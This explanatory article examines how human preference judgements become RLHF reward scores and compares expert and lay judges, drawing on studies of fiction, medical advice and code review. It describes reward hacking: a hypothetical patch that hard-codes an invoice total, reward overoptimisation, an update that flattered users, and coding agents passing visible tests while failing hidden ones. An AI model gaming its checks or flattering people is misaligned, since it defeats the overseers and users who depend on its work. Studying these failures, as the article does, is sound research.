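# Experts Who Value Method and Users Who Value Results in Human Feedback for AI

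## How human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. People compare outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Today it is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to continue text. Post-training also includes a newer technique in which a program, rather than a person, checks the model's answers. In the RLHF Book, an online textbook, the researcher Nathan Lambert assigns preferences that are hard to quantify to RLHF and tasks whose answers a program can verify to the newer technique.

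The judgements may come from specialists in the field of the task, paid raters with no particular training in it, or the users who asked the question and have to rely on the answer. A common claim is that specialists reward sound method and good workmanship, whereas ordinary users reward a result that seems to work. If that is right, the choice of judges shapes the kind of work a model learns to do. But the claim combines several ideas, which are easier to separate once it is clear how a vote becomes a number.

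### From votes to scores

The standard method comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a pool of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

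The reason for collecting comparisons is mostly practical. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. To connect that number with votes they use the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, starts by giving each item a positive strength p and setting the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network outputs numbers of either sign, so he writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) leaves:

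P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Rearranging the formula gives the score difference for any vote share: r_A - r_B = ln(P/(1 - P)). An even split gives a difference of zero. When Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest trained model, InstructGPT, with GPT-3, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of that is 1.73, so InstructGPT is 1.73 points ahead. The 85% is an average over many prompts, so this difference describes the two systems and not any particular pair of answers.

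Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of -ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores give to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.16 if that probability is 85% and 1.90 if it is 15%, and training shifts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 3 does not measure an absolute amount of quality, and developers have to set the zero point by convention. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that has remained in use, and does not claim that human judgement follows it.

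The score also reflects whatever reasons influenced the votes, good or bad. Preference data records which output a person judged better. People make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field. The contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Pooling votes from different groups does not produce a neutral human preference either, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The later section on whose judgement a reward model should learn discusses this problem.

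### An invoice with the wrong total

Suppose a user of accounting software reports that an invoice shows the wrong total and asks an AI model to fix it. Reply 1 hard-codes the correct total, so the program prints that figure whenever that one invoice comes up. Reply 2 repairs the rounding function that caused the error and adds a test, a short program that flags the error if it returns. Both replies make the invoice show the correct total.

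Reply 1 is plausible. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, lists the same pattern in its checklist for catching bad patches. The patch adds a special branch that routes the reported case around the defect without fixing it.

A hundred judges who look only at the screen would have no reason to prefer either reply, so their votes should split about evenly and the score difference should be near zero. If reply 1 has a slightly more confident message and 55 of the judges choose it for that reason, it leads by 0.20. If the same judges also see the changed code and 90 of them choose reply 2, reply 2 leads by 2.20, so the score difference changes sign although the replies are the same.

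### Four questions in the contrast between experts and users

In the story, the same judges cast every vote and only what they could look at changed, so we have no reason to read the last vote as the experts' and the others as the users'. The contrast between experts and users combines four separate questions: who judges, what the judge sees, what the judge values, and when the judge decides.

RLHF has long relied on contractors to judge answers on users' behalf. The contractors at OpenAI had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might misjudge what a user wanted. They did test whether preferences carried over between contractors. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the group predicted those of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors whose choices were used in training. The drop is small,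 but the raters were all hired contractors of much the same kind, so the result is no evidence about accountants, programmers or customers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as an assumption of the whole method that raters in a controlled setting match downstream users. Some data does come from end users. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between two answers shown side by side.

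What the judge sees may be the finished product, or the steps that led to it, or both. In the invoice case the product is the number on the screen and the steps are the changed lines of code. A programmer with twenty years' experience who sees only the screen cannot tell the replies apart, since the expertise has nothing to work on. A bookkeeper who has never programmed can receive every line of both patches, and may even get something out of them, because a line of code with one's own invoice number in it looks odd to anybody. (Developers can also reward each step separately, which is the subject of the section on process supervision.)

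Judges also differ in whether they care about the method or the result, and instructions can shift this without any change of judge. Ouyang and colleagues asked for helpfulness to come first while collecting training data, then for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first in the final evaluation. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues coached hired raters in the researchers' own criteria for a good summary. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At least for short summaries of Reddit posts, then, lay people can learn to apply a standard that someone else has set. Experts may also care only about the result, as when a programmer with an angry customer on the phone just wants the right number.

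The same distinction appears in mathematical models of preference. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, contrast two models of how a person chooses between two stretches of behaviour. In the standard model, the person adds up the rewards that occurred in each stretch. In the other, the person weighs the quality of the actions, so a reckless move that happened to turn out well gets less credit. A reward model fitted on the standard assumption will misinterpret the choices of people who judge by the quality of the actions.

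Timing is the easiest of the four to overlook. People give approval on sight as soon as the output appears, and hindsight feedback after the consequences are known. The user who accepts reply 1 on Monday may regret accepting it at the end of the month, when the next invoice comes out wrong, even though that user still cares only about totals and has not become an expert or read any code. Dandekar and colleagues use a driving example to show how much a judgement on sight depends on a guess about what follows. A car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it, and the short road is better only if the car will keep driving without a mistake. In their study, participants' preferences shifted with what the researchers had led them to believe about the driver's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues also ran into this difficulty when they asked contractors to mark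 outputs as potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how anyone would use the output.

A study that compares programmers who read the code with customers who look at the screen changes two things at once, and probably three, so any difference between the groups may have little to do with expertise. A programmer's vote for reply 2 is also ambiguous. The programmer may value the repair for its own sake, or may expect it to produce correct totals next year, which would be judging by results over a longer period. To find out which, a study would have to hold three of the answers fixed and vary the fourth.

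### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward is meant to measure. If the reward comes from votes on the screen alone, reply 1 is a reward hack because it earns full marks without fixing the fault. The problem is older than RLHF. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that when researchers rewarded models for sharing words with a reference text, the models produced clumsy strings of the right words.

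In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so quite different behaviours can get the same score. Training then drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce, such as typing in a total instead of tracing a rounding error.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the model's ordinary output this reward looks sound, because it ranks the best answer above the second best and the third rarely appears. But a procedure that seeks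 only the highest reward will end up giving the third answer, the worst of the three, every time.

Developers know this, so they limit training by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues write this penalty as a strength τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have shifted. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. The results for the three answers are as follows.

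| Penalty strength τ | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward climbs all the way down the table, while quality rises at first and then drops well below its starting point.

The same pattern has appeared with real judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising models against one reward model, with varying penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters approved of the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

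Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve more closely. Human votes were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models. When the team generated many answers and kept the one a small model scored highest, the gold score followed the parabola d(α - βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to its starting value at d = α/β, and keeps falling. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. In their set-up, the KL penalty did little more than stop training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

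The gold model is a simplified stand-in for a human judge. It always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the decline occurred without careless voting or disagreement between judges. Experts may well give a reward model a better target than users do, but the model will still be an estimate of that target from a limited number of votes, and hard optimisation will still exploit errors in that estimate. Rewards that use no human votes have the same weakness. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, coding agents passed the tests they could see but did worse on hidden tests that combined several features. At the upper end, the gap widened by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length.

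In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed almost anything a user said. Lambert describes the company's account in *Lecture 9*. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and in training that part outweighed the rest. The update did well on automatic tests, and the users who tried it preferred it. Expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery.

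## What experts and lay people prefer when they judge the same work

Users liked the GPT-4o update, while expert testers had doubts. This fits the common claim, but the groups differed in their task as well as their expertise, since the testers were looking for problems and the users wanted help with something. A fairer test gives both groups the same work, hides its source and asks the same question. Studies of fiction, mental health advice and general chatbot answers come close to that, and their results are mixed.

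### Trained writers and general readers

The most detailed comparison concerns literary prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts from the same instructions. Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who did not judge their own work. The general readers were 516 people with a college education, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The two groups made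 10,920 judgements in total.

On writing quality, experts favoured the human writers, with an odds ratio for AI text of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28), where 1 would mean no preference. General readers favoured the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82 (1.53 to 2.15). On style, experts again favoured the human writers (0.16), while general readers had no significant preference (1.06).

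These odds ratios imply that experts chose the AI text about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. The groups had opposite preferences, but the experts' preference for human text was closer to three to one than to the six- to eight-fold preferences the paper reports. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers must pick one of the two, the second figure is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The experts' ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to odds of about 0.36, or 27% of votes, rather than one vote in nine. The paper's predicted probabilities support this reading: in a later part of the experiment, a 58% share of the votes goes with a ratio of 1.87, and (0.58/0.42)² is 1.9.

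Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model fitted to the experts' votes would score the human excerpts 1.0 point higher than the AI excerpts on average, while one fitted to the general readers' votes would score the AI excerpts 0.3 points higher.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After this, the experts' preference reversed.

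| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio for AI text on quality | AI text's share of votes | Agreement within the group (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted only | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers | Prompted only | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

On style the swing was larger still, to odds ratios of 8.16 among experts and 16.65 among general readers.

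Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The general readers barely agreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because tastes vary, but careless reading would produce much the same result. Readers choosing almost at random, with a slight bias towards AI text, would also favour it 57% of the time and agree little beyond chance. The general readers' preference for AI text is therefore real on average, but we can infer little from it about any particular pair of excerpts. The experts' 58%, by contrast, came with a kappa of 0.67, so they largely agreed on which fine-tuned excerpts beat the human ones.

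Removing machine mannerisms seems to explain part of the reversal. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts chose an excerpt less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it, while general readers were much less sensitive to this. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the effect among experts, which leaves most of it unexplained.

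The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts simply reward human workmanship for its own sake. They judged the texts without labels, and most of their votes went to the machine once its mannerisms were gone. Their original preference may also partly reflect a shared style, because the expert readers and the human writers were the same people, and editors of thrillers might have voted differently.

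### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, collected written reasons from 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges, because votes alone do not show what a judge was attending to. Each reason was two to five sentences long and tied to snippets of the excerpts. The expert panel appears to be the one from the 2025 study, so the paper adds explanations to those votes but is not independent evidence of how experts vote.

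Lay judges wrote mainly about flow, organisation and clarity. They often called a passage "easier to follow", or said it had moved them without explaining how. The experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these devices served the piece's meaning.

This is the best support in the writing studies for the idea that specialists attend to craft. But people do not always know why they preferred something, and a writing programme teaches students a vocabulary for explaining their preferences. A lay reader put off by a lifeless character might be able to write only that the passage dragged. The stated reasons clearly show that the two groups talk about writing differently, but it is less certain that they voted for different reasons.

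### Giving each reader a set of weights

Another way to find out what readers value is to infer it from their ratings. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, begin with a simple model in which reader j gives story x a value

U_j(x) = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + ... + w_jd x_d

Here x_1 to x_d are measured features of the story, such as readability or topic variety, and the weights w represent how much the reader cares about each.

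Under this model, two readers can see exactly the same features and disagree about which story is better without either being mistaken. Suppose story A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic variety, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and variety a weight of 0.3 values A at 0.72 and B at 0.52. A reader with the opposite weights values A at 0.48 and B at 0.68.

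Real readers probably do not simply add up features, so the team used a more flexible method to estimate the weights. It measured 17 features in 1,471 stories from five existing datasets. For each of 101 readers, it trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher based on how the stories differed. A feature's weight was how much it helped the forest sort the pairs. These weights show that a feature mattered but not in which direction, so the team inferred the direction from the stories each group tended to favour.

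The team grouped the readers by how much each feature of the text affected their ratings, and found two clusters. One held mostly lay readers, whose ratings depended on sentence length, grammatical complexity, range of vocabulary and readability. The other held mostly critics and professional writers, who gave more weight to variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and the handling of emotion. Literature students fell into both clusters. The predictability of the text, a rough measure of originality, carried similar weight in each.

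Each of the five datasets used only one type of judge. Business students rated film synopses by ordinary writers and by a small language model, and workers from an online marketplace rated a large collection of short narratives. Critics and writers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and another panel of critics compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4. The business students favoured the AI text 58% of the time, compared with 2% and 13% for the two expert panels. The business students might well have sided with the critics if the alternative had been a *New Yorker* story.

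The rating forms also differed, and this may matter even more. The business students scored creativity, readability, relevance, understandability and attractiveness, and Marco and colleagues added these scores together to get each reader's preference. Two of the five scores concerned ease of reading, so it counted toward the total whatever the reader's taste. The critics who read the *New Yorker* set answered 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a test of creative thinking. Readability should therefore predict totals on the students' form better than totals on the critics' form.

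The range of texts in a dataset also affects the weights. If every story had sentences of the same length, a reader who hated long sentences would look indifferent to sentence length. Marco and colleagues see it as a strength that the clusters emerged without any information about the readers' expertise. But each forest learned from only one dataset, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the readers. The researchers acknowledge that their line between expert and non-expert is approximate and depends on the dataset. Their model is useful for describing how tastes can differ, but the excerpt study, in which both groups judged the same texts, is stronger evidence that experts and lay people do differ.

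### Medical and mental health advice

The gap may be wider in medicine, because a wrong answer can seem fine to someone without medical training. But the studies comparing physicians with lay people are small, and the two groups answered different questions.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answer the same 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, logic, urgency and potential harm. The lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and actionability (whether the advice gave them clear steps to take).

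| Average rating out of 5 | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Actionability (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Lay people trusted the models about equally, but their actionability ratings put the models in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings and spread them further apart. Only their ratings for ease of understanding reversed that order. The paper's claim that physicians told the models apart while lay people found them all about equally good therefore fits the trust ratings but not the actionability ratings. Within ChatGPT's 30 answers, the ones physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for lay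 people to understand (correlations of -0.37 and -0.38).

The design cannot show that the groups want different things, because the physicians did not rate ease of understanding. If they had, they might also have put Gemini first. The ratings were also noisy in both groups. Afolabi and colleagues report a reliability of 0.49 for the average of five physicians and 0.50 for the average of ten lay people. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.16 and 0.09, so one physician's rating of an answer poorly predicted another's.

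*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker contrast, but its data are weak evidence. Patients trusted GPT-5's rewrites of physicians' answers from real online consultations slightly more than the originals, at 4.95 against 4.60 out of 5. Medical experts rated the originals 5.00 for accuracy and the rewrites 3.00. The 3.00 has a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what one rating of 1 and one of 5 would produce, so the panel seems to have had only two members. Another entry in the same table pairs a mean of 4.00 with the same deviation, which is impossible for ratings from 1 to 5. The paper also describes its expert assessment as simulated in one place and human in another.

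Clinicians sometimes put other qualities ahead of accuracy when they explain a choice. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous models on a website and vote for an answer. By November 2025, 357 users had cast 1,571 votes, but they gave reasons for only 153. A language model sorted these reasons into categories. About a third cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. In the paper's abstract, clarity also comes ahead of accuracy, but in the results accuracy ranks second and clarity lower. Formatting also affected the votes. Using more bold text than the other answer, by one standard deviation, multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.9.

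When doctors explain why they prefer one of two answers, they name a difference between them. If both answers are correct, even a doctor who cares only about accuracy has to cite something else, so citing detail doesn't show that doctors value it more than being right. The clinicians gave their most thorough explanations when accuracy did decide their choice. One complained that a model had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

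MedArena's clinicians are also end users. They ask questions because they want answers, often ones they don't already know, and half of them voted within 55 seconds. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but incorrect answers may win too many votes under these conditions. The same physician may reward different things when checking somebody else's case against a list of criteria than when looking up a dose before the next patient comes in.

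A study with therapists is the clearest counterexample to the common claim. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, paired answers that licensed therapists had posted on a public website with answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama to the same questions. Then 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers on the same scales, without any mention of AI beforehand. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers higher for clarity, encouragement and respect. Neither group was very good at guessing which answers came from a machine.

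Each participant saw three questions, so the therapists judged only 69 pairs, and message board posts may not show therapists at their best. The researchers had also screened every answer for harmful content, which removed some faults that a professional might have caught. Even so, on the qualities the survey covered, the therapists, like the lay people, preferred the answers that did not come from therapists.

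Participants in the same study approved of the chatbots' answers, but 74% said they would rather seek help from a human therapist than from a chatbot. The therapists were reluctant to recommend chatbots for anything beyond general information, often because they feared incorrect or harmful advice. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn to score the chatbots' answers higher without taking these reservations into account.

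### How often experts agree with each other

Asking what experts prefer assumes that they prefer the same thing. MultiPref, a dataset Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, can be used to check this, because two experts and two crowd raters judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The experts were screened specialists, and both groups voted on a five-point scale. Jha (2026) reanalysed these votes in *Whose Gold?*.

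Jha found that the two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. This includes cases in which one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie, so they chose opposite winners less often than that. It is still a lot of disagreement for people whose votes are often treated as the correct answer. The dataset's creators had assumed that raters within each group would not vary.

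Jha's figures also give a rough estimate of how often the crowd raters agreed with each other. Both pairs of raters were unanimous on 27.6% of the items, and the experts agreed on 49.9%, so the crowd raters agreed on 55% of the items where the experts did. Those items were probably easier than the rest, so the crowd raters are unlikely to have agreed much more often than the experts overall. For the whole dataset, with both groups combined, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268, weighted so that near misses count less than complete contradictions. In the literary study, by contrast, the experts agreed far more than the lay readers.

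Jha compared the two groups only on the 2,885 items where each was unanimous. The expert and crowd verdicts differed on 23.6% of these items, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties within a group.

Ordinary variation between individuals could produce a reversal rate as high as the 9.2% that Jha found, even if the two groups had the same tastes. Suppose all the raters came from one population, 80% of which preferred the same answer on every item. Two raters would both choose the popular answer with a probability of 0.64 and both choose the other with a probability of 0.04. On items where two such pairs each agreed internally, the pairs would choose opposite winners 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04, divided by 0.68²).

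In MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, two groups of qualified judges disagreed about as much as experts and crowd raters did in MultiPref, though the two datasets used different questions and models. The benchmark's own authors and outside experts had both judged some of the same items. On the 246 items where neither group was split, their verdicts differed 30.5% of the time, and they picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

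There is also some evidence of a small systematic difference. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs, and all three models' judgments matched the crowd's more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. He first suspected noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge showed the smallest effect.

When Jha ranked the six models by their average results, experts' and lay people's judgments gave the same order. This is only limited reassurance, because switching groups moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which would almost certainly change the order in a ranking of twenty models. Reward models also learn from individual pairs rather than rankings, and a later section covers how mixed labels affect them.

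Developers often ask experts to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, before they judge work. This might help experts agree more, but some of what guides a choice seems hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) draws on 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts from seven creative fields. In every field, the criteria that could be stated did not fully account for people's choices. Longer lists of criteria and stronger AI judges did not close the gap, and it widened as more people judged. Optimising texts for the stated criteria moved them away from the unstated part of people's preferences.

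The paper does not equate this gap with individuals' tacit knowledge, and the figures do not show that the gap is larger for experts. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that the gap might persist anyway, because a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while good creative work may succeed in ways nobody thought to list, and because adding up separate scores cannot recover a judgement that a piece works as a whole. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it fits the result. An expert's vote may therefore contain information that the same expert's rubric leaves out.

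### Missing a fault or not minding it

Experts and lay people may vote differently for two reasons. The expert may notice a defect that the lay person missed but would object to just as strongly, as when a physician spots a wrong dose that a patient overlooked. Or both may notice the same feature and feel differently about it, as when a critic finds a plain, orderly paragraph dull and someone reading on the train appreciates it.

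Vote counts cannot distinguish between experts noticing defects that lay people miss and experts simply having different tastes, but the difference matters for training. If experts are noticing defects, their votes are a better estimate of what users would want if they knew more, and showing lay raters what to look for should narrow the gap. If tastes differ, the experts' votes reflect their own preferences rather than users', and more information will not change users' minds. A direct test would be to show lay judges the supposed defect and ask them to vote again. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence is indirect.

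Fine-tuning improved the AI text's standing with both groups, by about 1.3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale among experts and 0.5 among general readers. If general readers had liked the clichés and other mannerisms, removing them should have lost the AI text votes. General readers seem instead to have shared some of the experts' dislikes, but either noticed the faults less or minded them less. This reading is tentative because fine-tuning changed much more than the mannerisms, and the two conditions did not cover the same authors and models.

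Both causes probably affect the medical ratings. A lay person is unlikely to notice that an answer omits a serious diagnosis, which is a failure of detection. But the same person is the best available judge of whether the answer was easy to follow, and a physician's preference for the fuller version doesn't show that the lay person is wrong.

Training raters can also close a gap between expert and lay judgments without revealing its cause. The lay raters whom Stiennon and colleagues coached may have learned to see faults they had overlooked or to apply a standard they did not share, and agreement figures cannot show which.

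These comparisons cannot show that experts value a sound process for its own sake, because the judges saw only finished excerpts and answers and had no information about how the writer or model produced them. An expert who praises a paragraph's syntax, or a physician who finds an answer logically consistent, is praising a quality of the finished text.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing that AI had written some of the excerpts they preferred. Many no longer trusted their own sense of quality, and they began to see the purpose of writing in the process and the intention behind it. They raised process only after they had voted and had learned something about the source that the text didn't show. Software is a better place to look for a professional interest in method, since maintainers who review code can read the changed lines as well as run the result.

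## Why specialists care how the work was done

Software maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a shared project, might reject the invoice patch with the hard-coded total for several reasons. The special case suggests that other invoices will still come out wrong. It also leaves an invoice number where the next programmer won't expect one. And a maintainer may simply think it a shabby way to fix a fault, even if it would never cause another problem.

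So craft can matter as evidence of defects that the result does not show, as a convention that helps people work together, or as something worth having in itself. To help tell these apart, we can ask whether the method would still matter if somebody could check the result perfectly. For the patch, a perfect check would reveal every fault in what the program does on any invoice it will ever process.

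If a perfect check could show that every future total would be right, a maintainer would no longer need good craft as evidence that the code works. Conventions would still matter, but only as long as somebody had to read or change the code, since knowing that a program works does not tell a newcomer where to make the next change. A maintainer who values good work for its own sake would still object to a poorly written patch, even if it passed the check and nobody ever had to read it.

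Why experts care about method affects what developers need from them. If experts treat the method as evidence of a good result, a better test of the result could replace their votes. If they want the work to follow conventions, a style guide or an automatic formatter can enforce many of them. If they value the method for itself, the developer has to decide whether to train a model on a preference that may do nothing for its users.

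### Code that passes its tests and fails review

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge code that has already passed its tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, which scores a fix by running automated tests on it. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supplied 95 of the issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to check whether the tests were rejecting valid fixes, and maintainers found a valid fix among them for only one issue in 27.

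The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

METR also mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these on second review, although most of the rejected changes did not fail by much, since the maintainers rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable. A single maintainer's judgment is noisy, like that of the MultiPref experts, who often disagreed in their votes.

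To allow for this noise, METR divided the merge rate for AI changes by 68%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of a typical model's attempts passed the tests and about 23% passed review, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The results were similar under a looser standard, which counted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

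The adjustment is less certain than it looks, because it depends on only 47 changes and METR's margin of error doesn't account for that small sample. A standard 95% interval around 68% of 47 runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, and even 16 points would be a large gap. METR puts much less weight on its other finding, that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores. That trend nearly disappears when only the models that were the best at the time are counted.

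When maintainers rejected a change, they chose a main reason. Two of the options, failing to fix the issue properly and breaking other code, were faults in what the program does. Maintainers who chose these were using the method as evidence about the result. They had read the code and found a defect that the tests missed, and they would presumably have been just as happy with a test that caught it. The remaining option was code quality, which covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Most of that is convention, though verbose code also makes faults harder to find. METR's form had no separate option for craft as an end in itself. A maintainer who found a correct and conventional change ugly would presumably have chosen code quality too, so the study cannot show how common that motive is.

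The reasons attempts fell short varied by model. Claude 4 Opus got few more merges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts passed tests that the earlier model's would have failed, and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, lists faults in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff, rather than the maintainers, reviewed 15 of the changes and judged none of them ready to merge. The middle column below groups the faults by why a reviewer would object to them.

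| Fault | Why a reviewer would mind | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | The result is defective | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | Evidence about present and future defects | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | Convention | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | Mostly convention | 73% | 75% |
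| Verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | Evidence and convention | 64% | 50% |

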